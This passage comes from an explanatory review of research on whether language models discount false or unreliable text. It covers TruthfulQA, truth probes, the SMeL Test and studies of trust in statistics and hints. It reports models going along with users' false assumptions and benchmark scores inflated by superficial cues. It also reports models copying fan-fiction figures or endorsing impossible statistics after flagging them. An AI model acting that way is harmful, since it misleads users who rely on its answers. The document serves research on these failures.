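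Random errors did not overwhelm the correct answer in the same way. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that reproduced frequencies would give the correct answer a 20 per cent share. The 86-million-parameter models gave it 36.1 per cent, or 31.4 per cent when Krestnikov counted only solutions of equal length.

One objection is that a false rule in algebra can be perfectly consistent, while lies about the real world eventually conflict with known facts. Krestnikov found some support for this. When he added checks from other areas of mathematics to the problems with coherent errors, pair accuracy rose from 47.2 to 70.9 per cent in the smallest models and from 51.4 to 60.5 per cent in the largest. He did not measure the share in this test, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A propagandist can also avoid such conflicts with claims that few other texts could contradict,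 such as those about an opponent's secret motives.

Krestnikov also tried the experiment on ordinary prose, using 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. In the coherent version of the experiment, he replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". He trained models on equal amounts of original and altered text, then tested them on both versions of 2,000 new paragraphs. The models gave the original a higher probability in 45.9 to 48.7 per cent of pairs, depending on model size, so they did not favour the true version.

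When he replaced each name with a random one of the same type, the models favoured the original in about 70 per cent of pairs. This figure can't be interpreted as a preference for truth. A typical paragraph had eight names to replace, so there were far too many false versions to list, and a model that reproduced frequencies would favour the original in nearly every pair.

The models in the Wikipedia test were trained only on these paragraphs, half of which had been altered. A commercial model's training data includes a vast number of other documents about Paris, so it contains much more evidence against the swap. Krestnikov's models are also far smaller than commercial ones, and most were trained only on mathematics. He makes no claims about commercial systems. His results suggest that the training objective doesn't favour truth by itself. They don't show how much a large model can infer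 from the rest of its training data, or whether it represents truth internally even when its predictions follow the majority.

### TruthfulQA and popular misconceptions

Popular misconceptions are coherent errors that many real documents repeat. In 2021, *TruthfulQA* tested several language models on 817 questions that invite such errors. The paper introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that has a high probability in the training data. If models give false answers because they imitate their training data, larger models should give more false answers, since they imitate the data better.

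The results fitted this prediction. The largest models were generally the least truthful, and the largest in one family was 17 per cent less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The best model answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for a person with internet access.

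Two checks suggest that the wording of the questions was not the main cause. Changing one to three words turned the questions into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better than smaller ones on these. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores.

But the test was harder than everyday use, because the researchers discarded some draft questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. The test also counted "No comment" as truthful, so small models could score well without knowing the right answer. The larger models gave more informative answers, but only 21 per cent of the best model's answers were both true and informative.

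The trend towards more falsehoods in larger models has not lasted. Lin, Chua and Evans (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, wrote that the most capable models now often scored highest. Even base models seemed to improve with size, though the researchers were unsure whether this held when models wrote their own answers. Assistants scored well above base models of similar general ability, so post-training probably explains much of the progress. The best model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance.

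*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that more recent models approach human performance on the new version of TruthfulQA, but high scores are weaker evidence than they look. The original multiple-choice version was so flawed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6 per cent without seeing the questions, as TurnTrout (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA*. One weakness was that several wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so a test-taker could pick the odd one out. Lin, Chua and Evans replaced this version with pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Nearly all models scored higher on the pairs, which suggests that they had not been relying on the trick.

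The pairs have a different flaw, which is that the right answer can often be identified without seeing the question. Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six superficial features of the answers, such as their length and the number of words like "no" and "not", and it chose correctly 68.9 per cent of the time. Negation was the most useful clue, because the right answer to a question about a myth is often that something does not happen. They also cite earlier work in which a small language model trained on the answers alone reached 83 per cent.

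These figures don't prove that leading models use such clues, or that they know little about common myths. When Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs with the strongest clues, the ranking of 14 openly available models stayed much the same. But the score alone isn't enough to tell whether models have stopped repeating misconceptions. The questions have also been public since 2021, and developers may have trained their models with the test in mind.

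A model can also recognise a misconception and still go along with it. *MedRedFlag* (2026) tested how models answer real health questions that contain a false assumption. GPT-5 addressed the false assumption in 88 per cent of its answers but went along with it in 73 per cent, so at least 61 per cent did both. Since the false assumption came from the user's question, this result doesn't show that the model had learned the misconception in training.

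### Errors that are not in the training data

Language models also produce falsehoods that no document contains. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-fitted base model will make errors even if its training data has none. Their argument compares writing a true statement with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

A language model assigns a probability to every statement, so anyone can turn it into a classifier by accepting statements above some threshold and rejecting the rest. Kalai and colleagues test this classifier on an equal mixture of true statements from the training distribution and randomly chosen errors. They then show that

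error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible errors. For a person's birthday, V/E is 1/364, since one date is right and the other 364 are wrong. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the data at the chosen threshold. Training tends to make δ small, because a model could otherwise lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities.

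If a fact follows no pattern and the model has never seen it, classifying it is little better than guessing, so the classification error is close to one half. By the formula, almost every answer the model writes could then be wrong. This is also why facts that appear only once in the training data matter. If many birthdays appear once, many more probably don't appear at all, and a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how many are missing from how many appear once.

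A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make none of these errors, but it would predict ordinary text poorly. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training often fails to remove the errors because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores best by always guessing. They suggest telling the model how confident it should be before answering and penalising errors accordingly. If the required confidence is 90 per cent, a wrong answer would lose nine points, and a guess with a 70 per cent chance of being right would lose two points on average.

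This remedy would help less with false training data. When a model invents a birthday, the true date is missing from its data, whereas a myth is in the data, often many times. If a model's confidence matches the counts in the reversed bridge example, its confidence in the wrong year is 70 per cent. Requiring 90 per cent confidence would stop it from answering, but if 95 of the 100 documents had the wrong year, it would still give that year.

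Larger models and more training can reduce some errors but make others more likely. *TruthfulQA* gives the example of GPT-3 answering 14,812 when asked for 1241 × 123. The correct answer is 152,643. GPT-3 had not learned multiplication well enough, and a model that fits its training data better should make fewer such errors. But a better fit to documents that repeat a myth can make the model more likely to repeat it.

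## Do models represent whether a statement is true?

A model that repeats a popular myth may still have computed internally that the myth is false. Krestnikov's experiments did not settle whether this happens. Researchers investigate it by examining a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. If true and false statements produce consistently different activations, the model has information it could use to discount false text.

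### How a truth probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token and passes the lists to the next layer. A truth probe is a simple classifier that takes one of these lists and estimates whether a statement in the text is true.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, followed a standard recipe. They started with statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France." They fed each one to a model and recorded the activations at the final full stop, where the model has processed the whole sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, this gives 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers. For each layer, they then fitted a formula to the labels:

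P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

h is the list of activations for one statement, μ is the average of these lists over all the probe's training statements, and w contains one weight for each activation, fitted without changing the language model. The function σ converts the result into a probability that the statement is true. The weights define a "truth direction", and the further a statement's activations lie in that direction, the higher the probability the probe gives it.

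Finally, the researchers test the probe on new statements. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A high score means that the activations contain information that separates the two groups. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that an accurate probe may have found something merely associated with truth. The model also may not use this information when it answers questions.

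Azaria and Mitchell built an early truth probe in 2023. According to Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, its verdicts also correlated with sentence length and word frequency. Burns and colleagues had already found a way to do without labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They answered each question both "yes" and "no", and looked for a direction that gave the two versions probabilities p and q with a low value of

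(1 − p − q)² + min(p, q)².

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, so the method favours consistent and definite answers. But a character's opinions can be just as consistent and definite as the truth. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark instead trained probes on simple, uncontroversial statements labelled true or false. The probes worked across topics, and shifting a model's activations along the truth direction made it more likely to call a false statement true.

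### Do probes work on new kinds of statements?

A probe that is almost perfect on one kind of statement can fail on another. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about cities, and from layer 4 onwards the probes scored close to 1 on similar statements. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly all the false statements above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds. The early layers may represent only that Paris and Australia don't belong together, with the word "not" taking effect later.

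Researchers have disagreed about how far probes generalise. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on seven datasets did not transfer between them. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple facts could outperform probes trained on exam questions, even when both were tested on exam questions.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile such results. It tested Llama-3.3-70B on statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but barely worked, with a score of about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user or was told to pretend to be dishonest. A single probe trained on all these cases worked on all of them. A general truth direction therefore seems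 to exist, but researchers may need examples of each kind of lie to find it.

The transfer between fact and fiction limits how useful the signal is for discounting. In this test, "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counted as true. If the signal is the same for accurate statements about a novel and accurate statements about the world, it can't separate novels from news by itself.

Unfamiliar wording also weakens the signal. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typing errors to statements, translated them, or rearranged them in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*. Probes that scored at least 0.96 on simple statements did worse as the wording became less like ordinary text, even when the researchers retrained them on the altered statements. The problem was therefore in the model's activations and not only in the probes.

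### Why prediction might produce a truth signal

The training objective has no term for truth, so it is not obvious why a model would represent it. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models may do so because true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. For example, a page that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to include the claim that the Earth is flat. A model that recognises the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

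One test of whether falsehoods cluster in real text used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1 per cent of events were false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak evidence, because the labels record whether an article says an event happened, so an accurate report that a meeting did not take place would count as containing a false event.

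The researchers then created artificial data in which this pattern was certain to hold. Each training sequence had four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". With probability ρ, both attributes were correct. Otherwise, both were random. If there are many possible attributes, a model that knows which kind of sequence it is reading saves

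−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ) bits

of loss on the last token. The saving is 1 bit if half the sequences are true, and 0.08 bits if 99 per cent are. The tabloid's name reduced the loss on the bridge's opening year in the same way, except that here the model has to use the first statement as its cue.

The simplest model they studied is a transformer, the usual design for language models, with only one layer. It stores information in a long list of numbers with two entries for every word. The word's input entry registers that it has appeared, and its output entry makes it more likely to come next. With all learned strengths set to 1 and the adjustments for word position left out, training produces these rules:

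- A country adds 1 to its capital's output entry and subtracts 1 from its own input entry.
- A capital adds 1 to its country's input entry and subtracts 1 from its own output entry.

After "France Paris", these contributions cancel exactly. After "France Rome", four remain: plus 1 each for Paris as output and Italy as input, and minus 1 each for France as input and Rome as output.

When the model reaches "Japan", it averages the contributions of all three tokens and adds the result to Japan's input entry. It then normalises the whole list by dividing it by its length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries).

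| At the word "Japan" | After "France Paris" | After "France Rome" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokyo's output entry before normalisation | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Length of the list | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Tokyo's output entry after normalisation | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Paris's output entry after normalisation | 0 | 0.33 |
| Probability of Tokyo among 20 capitals | 76% | 35% |

The leftovers from the false statement make the list longer, so normalisation shrinks Tokyo's entry and the model becomes less confident. It is still too confident, because the second capital in a false sequence is random and each capital should ideally get a probability of 5 per cent. Normalisation also lets a linear probe read the signal. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation, no linear probe could separate true from false statements at the attribute token.

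In this model, a statement is "true" if it pairs a subject with the attribute that usually follows it in the training data. If most sequences had paired France with Rome, the model would have treated "France Paris" as false.

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a fuller version, which learned all its weights from sequences built from 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with 99 per cent of the sequences true. The model memorised the correct pairs within about 1,000 batches of training examples. At that stage, it predicted the correct second attribute almost with certainty, even after a false first statement. A truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and the model became less confident after false statements at around the same time. It makes sense for memorisation to come first, because a model can't detect a mismatch with a fact it hasn't learned.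 This version never developed the signal when every training sequence was true.

Small transformers trained on English sentences went through the same two phases. They learned one relation at a time, such as where people work, so this experiment did not test whether a truth signal for one relation would carry over to another.

In Llama-3-8B, which was trained on ordinary text, the correct answer in the next sentence was about 4.6 times less probable after false sentences in the prompt than after true ones. Shifting the activations in the "true" direction tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. These results fit the theory, but they don't show that Llama-3-8B detects falsehood by cancellation, because it might have continued a pattern of wrong answers in the prompt. Ravfogel and colleagues think large models are unlikely to use this mechanism.

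### Do models infer what kind of author is writing?

Joshi and colleagues propose a related explanation, the persona hypothesis, in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. Truthful authors may share features such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model could learn to recognise this type of author, or persona, and use it to predict what such an author will say on other subjects.

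If so, a model might adopt a persona before it starts to answer. Joshi and colleagues gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, and trained a probe on its activations at the end of each question. The probe scored about 65 per cent at predicting whether the answer would be truthful, which is better than guessing but not reliable.

They also fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions. On other, factually unrelated questions, the share of answers rated truthful rose from 39 to 74 per cent when scored by an automatic judge, and from 32 to 58 per cent when scored by human judges. Training on false answers lowered both figures to 10 per cent or less. The model may have learned to adopt a truthful persona, but the researchers acknowledge that it may also have learned that "no" is often the right answer in this test. On a separate set of misconceptions,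 truthful training raised the score only from 54 to 59 per cent, which is well within the margin of error.

A better-controlled experiment used invented arithmetic operations. Each operation had a true and a false meaning, so applying one to 3 and 2 might correctly give 5 (addition) or wrongly give 1 (subtraction). Each equation began with its author's name. In one version of the data, some authors were reliable about every operation and others about none. A small model trained on this version correctly extended a new author's reliability or unreliability to an operation it had never seen that author use. In the other version, each author was reliable about different operations, and the model showed no clear pattern.

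Probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the first model's activations before it wrote anything. They recovered the true answer for at least 92 per cent of equations and the false one for at least 79 per cent, whichever kind of author was named. For an unrelated answer, the figure was at most 48 per cent. The model apparently computed both answers and then output the one that fit the author.

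Ravfogel and colleagues present their co-occurrence account as a simple way to quantify the persona hypothesis, but the two make different predictions. If a formal, well-written report contains only claims that are new to the model, the persona hypothesis predicts that the style could lead the model to treat them as true, while the co-occurrence account says the model has no familiar claim to judge them by. If the report begins with a known falsehood, the co-occurrence account predicts that the model will treat the next claim as less likely to be true, however professional the style.

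Alpaca's activations at the end of a question fit the persona hypothesis better, although some of those questions contained false assumptions that the model could have checked. The four-token sequences had no style, so a truth signal can arise without stylistic cues. Large models may well use both style and the truth of surrounding statements as evidence. A deceiver could therefore surround a lie with familiar truths as well as imitate a respectable style.

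### Truth, plausibility or common opinion?

Probes may measure how plausible a statement sounds, or how many people believe it, instead of whether it is true. According to Schouten and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann are among those who have raised this objection. The statement that Paris is in France is true, familiar and widely believed, so a probe trained on such examples could learn any of these features.

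Haller and colleagues' results support the objection, since the signal weakened as the wording became less familiar. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026), researchers trained probes only to tell likely text from unlikely text, then tested them on true and false statements. One type of probe transferred better than the other, and the researchers took this as evidence that it captured truthfulness. But it could also have transferred better if the true statements were more plausible than the false ones.

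Probes on the middle layers correctly classify negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," which are true but unusual to write. The probes must therefore measure more than how common the wording is. They could still be measuring common opinion, since everyone agrees that Paris is not in Australia.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared false statements that historical figures such as Darwin would have believed with false statements they would have rejected. The direction that separated these two groups had almost no overlap with the truth direction (a cosine of −0.003, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the same direction). So the probe was not simply detecting what the historical figure would have said. But people today reject both groups of statements, so this comparison can't show whether the probe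 tracks truth or present-day opinion. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may track coherence or likelihood.

Popular myths are a better test, because many people believe them. Haller and colleagues' probes scored at least 0.75 on the original wording of TruthfulQA. But they trained the probes on other TruthfulQA answers, and Namjoo and colleagues' classifier could often pick the right answer using superficial features such as negation. So it is uncertain whether models have a truth signal that would help them reject a falsehood that most of their training data supports.

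### Does a model use the signal when it learns a new claim?

Models seem to use something like a truth signal when processing text. Schouten and colleagues gave models pairs of statements such as "Four children are playing in some water" and "The children are wet". When the researchers shifted the activations for the first statement along a truth direction, the probe's output for the second tended to change. Unrelated sentences also affected the probe's output, so the models did not use context perfectly.

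Other experiments show that a probe can detect a truth signal that doesn't help the model answer correctly. When Ying and colleagues shifted activations along directions specific to one kind of statement, a smaller Llama model usually became slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but shifting them along the general truth direction made it slightly worse. Probes are sometimes more accurate than a model's own answers, but this doesn't mean the model is hiding what it knows. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found in *Cognitive Dissonance* that the probes' advantage often came from better-calibrated confidence on uncertain questions.

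A model that represents the *Harrow Vale Gazette*'s April Fools' page as unreliable can better predict that other statements on the page will be false. But when the model first trains on the page's story about a bicycle ban, the loss on that story is no lower if the model links the ban only to the page than if it links the ban to Harrow Vale in general. The general link would increase the loss only if other training documents described people cycling there legally.

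Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments don't test this, because their false attributes were random and gave the model no consistent false claim to learn. Sturgeon and colleagues' role-play experiments come closer to testing it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on 300 answers in the voice of each historical figure, then probed it on claims that the figure believed but are now known to be false. Training raised these claims' scores by only 0.05 on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. When challenged, the model defended the claims 14 per cent of the time. It had learned to speak as the figure without adopting many of the figure's mistakes, which is a form of discounting.

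More intensive training had a larger effect. One method trained the model on a written account of the character's outlook and self-descriptions in the character's voice. This raised the truth signal for the false claims by 0.12, and the model then defended those claims 62 per cent of the time. Training can therefore change the truth signal as well as what the model says.

The model already had evidence against these historical errors, and it could attribute them to a familiar character. The Harrow Vale story is a harder case because the model has no information that contradicts it.

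## Can models judge the sources they are given to read?

A model that reads the *Harrow Vale Gazette*'s bicycle story in its prompt might not recognise that it comes from the April Fools' edition, or it might recognise this and still tell the user that cycling is banned. Both failures produce the same wrong answer, so researchers have to test both whether a model can identify a bad source and whether reading one changes its answers.

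Models that search the web for their users read many bad sources. In 2024, some of Google's AI-written search summaries advised people to put glue on pizza and eat rocks. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) reports that the model had apparently treated joking Reddit posts and articles from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, as serious.

### Facts found only in an unreliable source

For their test, Ahdritz and Kleiman invented US government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so a model could know only what it read about them. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write documents in the style of three sources they treated as reliable (*Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times* and Wikipedia) and four less reliable ones (Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan fiction site, and conspiratorial texts by unknown authors). Each document had a label naming its supposed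 source.

In the simplest task, the model had to answer a question such as the size of an agency's budget. The only document with an answer came from 4chan, the fan fiction site or an unknown author, and the other 15 documents were irrelevant web pages. The prompt told the model to discard less trustworthy sources and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Ahdritz and Kleiman counted any other answer as an error.

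Two further tasks added a document from a reliable source. In one, the documents gave slightly different figures, and the model had to choose the reliable one. For example, an encyclopaedia article gave an agency's budget as $11 billion, while a character in a story remembered reading that it was $9.5 billion. In the other, each document contained a different fact, and the model had to write a factual summary without using anything from the unreliable document.

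The table shows how often five models failed when the unreliable document was fan fiction. The last two columns are averages over the three reliable sources.

| Model | Fan fiction is the only source | Fan fiction contradicts a reliable source | Summary of both documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 26.3% | 39.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.8% | 22.2% | 80.3% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 3.9% | 37.9% |
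| o3 | 99.8% | 4.7% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 10.7% | 13.8% |

When the story was the only source, every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always copied the story's figure. Results were similar for 4chan and unknown authors, although Gemini's error rate fell to 37 per cent for 4chan and 47 per cent for unknown authors. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them.

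The prompt also required the models to write only the answer, so they could not say, as a careful assistant might, that the only figure they could find came from fan fiction. Some models also suspected that the information was fictional, and a model that treats the question as a reading exercise has little reason to refuse. The high error rates are therefore good evidence that these models rarely refused to answer, but weaker evidence that they would mislead a user who let them explain where the figure came from.

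### Choosing between two sources

When the documents disagreed, a model that couldn't tell an encyclopaedia from fan fiction would have chosen the wrong figure about half the time. All five did much better than that, so they must have recognised some difference in quality. Ahdritz and Kleiman also report that, when asked separately, every model could correctly say which sources were better. So when the story was the only source, the models failed mainly because they didn't act on this knowledge.

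They conclude that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, do much better on all three tasks. Their figures clearly support this only when sources contradict each other. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 copied a lone unreliable source as often as GPT-4o did, and it used more of the fan fiction in its summaries. Larger models did not reliably do better either. Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters did no better on contradictions than the version with 8 billion.

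The order of the documents also affected some models, though it has nothing to do with how reliable the documents are. Llama 3.3 70B tended to favor whichever source came first, while GPT-4o often favored the later one.

The researchers repeated the contradiction task with 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from a site that fact-checkers or Wikipedia had marked as unreliable. They inserted a trivial invented fact into both articles, such as the colour of a politician's shirt, and made it different in each. Error rates rose from 20 to 29 per cent for GPT-4o and from 9 to 24 per cent for Gemini. The articles were closer in style than an encyclopaedia entry and a 4chan post, which may have made the sources harder to tell apart.

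Gemini's errors need a different explanation. It answered "I don't know" in 22 per cent of cases, which the test counted as wrong, and gave the unreliable site's colour in only about 2 per cent. When the researchers prompted it to explain one of the "I don't know" answers, it described Reuters as the more trustworthy source but cited the conflict between the documents. It had identified the better source but not relied on it, though "I don't know" would harm a user less than the wrong colour.

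The models had more chances to lose track of a warning when they wrote summaries. Gemini gave the clearest example in the test of using a source it had identified as bad. At the start of its reasoning, it wrote that fan fiction is "not a factual source" and that it should use the story only if another document supported it. No other document did, but Gemini's draft mentioned that the agency might run grant programmes, an idea that appeared only in the story, and its final summary named the fictional programme.

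### Statistics that can't be right

A reader can learn something about a source from its web address before reading it. But when a colleague sends an analysis, the reader may have to check the analysis itself. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) ran more than a million trials to test whether models do this. They used Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, and two open models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since, but the models tested are much closer to current systems than those in the SMeL Test.

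In each trial, the model read a workplace message thread in which four sources gave conflicting information about the same quantity, then made its own estimate. One source was an analyst, and the researchers varied the support given for the analyst's figure. The analyst gave only a number, described a sensible method, or described the method and added statistics, some of which were impossible.

In the version about a company's customers, the analyst reports that 75 per cent of 2,400 customers stayed, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74.97 to 75.03 per cent. The interval is meant to show how far chance could have moved the result. For a sample of this size, it should extend on either side by about

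1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7 percentage points. The analyst's interval extends only 0.03 points, which would require about eight million customers.

The flaw in the advertising version is harder to spot. The analyst describes an experiment in 14 regions and reports a p-value of 0.00003, the probability of a result at least as strong if the advertising had no effect. But there are only 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two equal groups, so this method can't give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. In the version about disease, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater measurements and clinical cases, although errors in such data limit the correlation to about 0.75.

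Pradhan and Goley first asked the models to review the analyst's claim by itself. All six named the flaw in the customer data in at least 95 per cent of reviews. The rate ranged from 20 to 97 per cent for the disease data and was at most 23 per cent for the advertising data. The models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so these rates don't show how well the models would separate good statistics from bad ones in practice.

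The table compares Opus 4.5's reviews with its behaviour in the thread. The last three columns show the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on its estimate. If all four had equal influence, the share would be 25 per cent.

| Subject | Opus names the flaw in a separate review | Analyst's influence with a method but no statistics | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
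| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Advertising | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Disease | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

The disease data are the best evidence that a model can recognise a flaw and still fail to act on it. Opus almost always found the flaw in a separate review, yet the impossible correlation gave the analyst more influence than a valid one did. With the advertising data, Opus usually missed the flaw even when reviewing the claim alone, so it failed there mainly because it didn't recognise the flaw.

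The customer data partly contradict the paper's general conclusion that models treat fabricated statistics as valid. Opus gave the analyst no more influence when the analysis included the impossible interval than when it included no statistics, and Sonnet and GPT-5.4 did roughly the same. But this may still be too much trust, because an impossible result is also a reason to doubt the rest of the analyst's work. When no method was described, the analyst's share was only 29 per cent.

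When the analyst used technical language to describe a method that didn't suit the question, they usually influenced the models only slightly more than when they gave just a number. The models seem to recognize a suitable analysis fairly well, but they often don't check whether its numbers are possible.

The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. In the threads about customers, Opus questioned the impossible interval in 15 per cent of trials, Sonnet in 29 per cent and Haiku in 24 per cent. Of the trials in which they questioned it, Opus still went on to endorse the analyst in 65 per cent, Sonnet in 48 per cent and Haiku in 77 per cent. In one trial, Sonnet called the interval suspicious but then decided to give the analyst significant weight. In the disease threads, none of the three questioned the correlation in more than about 6 per cent of trials. Most of the time, the models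 did not use their ability to find the flaw.

Pradhan and Goley also trained probes on the activations of Qwen and OLMo to separate valid from impossible statistics, then tested the probes on a different subject. The probes scored 0.87 for Qwen and 0.88 for OLMo when the model read the claim alone, but only 0.52 and 0.56 in the thread. Chance is 0.5, and the scoring is generous because it also credits a probe that consistently ranks the claims the wrong way round. The researchers therefore found something like a validity signal when the models reviewed a claim, but not when the models combined sources. They acknowledge that their probes could have missed a signal in a more complicated form.

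### What the speaker stands to gain

A speaker's motives can also make a claim suspect. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, began with a game in which one player guessed the number of coloured circles in a picture, then saw another player's number and could revise the guess. That number was either deliberate advice or the other player's real answer, seen in secret. A rival has a reason to give bad advice but not to write down a wrong answer in private. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, like people, moved further towards the secretly observed answers than towards the advice. They also took more notice of the other player when the players shared an interest in winning.

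In the next experiment, 16 speakers recommended a financial product, a property or a medical treatment. They ranged from strangers to loved ones, and the reward for making the recommendation also varied. Wu and colleagues compared the models' opinions with those of an ideal listener, who assumes that a speaker weighs two payoffs:

speaker's goal = λ × listener's benefit + (1 − λ) × speaker's benefit

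Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure altruism. Suppose the listener loses 5 points and the speaker gains 10 if the speaker recommends a bad product. For a stranger with λ = 0.1, recommending it is worth 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 10 = 8.5 points. For a friend with λ = 0.9, it is worth −3.5, so the friend would not recommend it. A recommendation from the friend is therefore better evidence than the same recommendation from the stranger.

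The researchers asked each model how benevolent the speakers were and how attractive the rewards were, then calculated what an ideal listener with those views would conclude. GPT-4o's opinions of the products had a correlation of 0.91 with these conclusions, where 1 is a perfect match. The other large models without built-in reasoning scored between 0.79 and 0.88. Reasoning models did worse. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini scored about 0.7, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.33. When DeepSeek-R1 was advising a user, rather than receiving the recommendation itself, its correlation was −0.14, so it was not taking sensible account of the speakers' motives.

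Performance fell sharply on 300 real YouTube sponsorship messages with the brand names removed. The correlations for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. The models' opinions of a product had little to do with how trustworthy they considered the channel or how much they thought it gained from the deal. When the researchers added a reminder about motives, the correlations were higher for short transcripts than for long ones, which suggests that other details were distracting the models.

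The test itself may explain part of the drop. Every message was a paid promotion, so the speakers' motives probably differed less than in the experiment with friends and strangers. A real sales pitch also contains information about the product, and a model that uses it will depart from an ideal listener who considers only motives. The low correlation shows that the models did not consistently apply their own views of the speaker. It doesn't show that they believed the advertisements, since the researchers had no independent measure of how good the products were. These models are now old, and the result may not hold for current ones.

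### When the prompt states how reliable the source is

A model doesn't have to recognize that a source is useless if the prompt says so outright. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice exam questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", or with the hint attributed to the user's friend or dog. They tested recent but very small versions of Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4 and SmolLM3, with roughly two to four billion parameters. They needed small models because they sampled up to 500 answers to each question under each condition.

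All three models moved towards the hinted answer, whoever gave the hint. The professor had the most influence, and the dog had about as much as the friend. In one piece of reasoning, Qwen wrote that it "must trust the Dog's intuition".

Guo and colleagues then told Qwen and Gemma exactly how accurate an independent predictor was. Suppose that the predictor is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If option X is correct, the predictor names it with probability r. If X is wrong, the predictor names it with probability (1 − r)/3. The likelihood ratio of the hint is therefore

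r / ((1 − r)/3) = 3r / (1 − r).

A predictor that is right 25 per cent of the time has a ratio of 1, so its hint provides no evidence. If the predictor is always wrong, the ratio is 0 and the model should rule out the option in the hint.

| Stated accuracy of the predictor | What Bayes' rule requires | Qwen chooses the hinted option | Gemma chooses the hinted option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No hint | – | 49% | 49% |
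| 0% | Rule the option out | 79% | 73% |
| 25% | No change | 85% | 72% |
| 95% | Multiply the odds by 57 | 94% | 75% |

Both models were far more likely to choose an option after a predictor that is always wrong named it. Gemma hardly distinguished between a useless predictor and an excellent one. Qwen was more sensitive to the stated accuracy, and its average change for the 95 per cent predictor was close to what Bayes' rule requires. But it also responded to the 25 per cent predictor, which it should have ignored.

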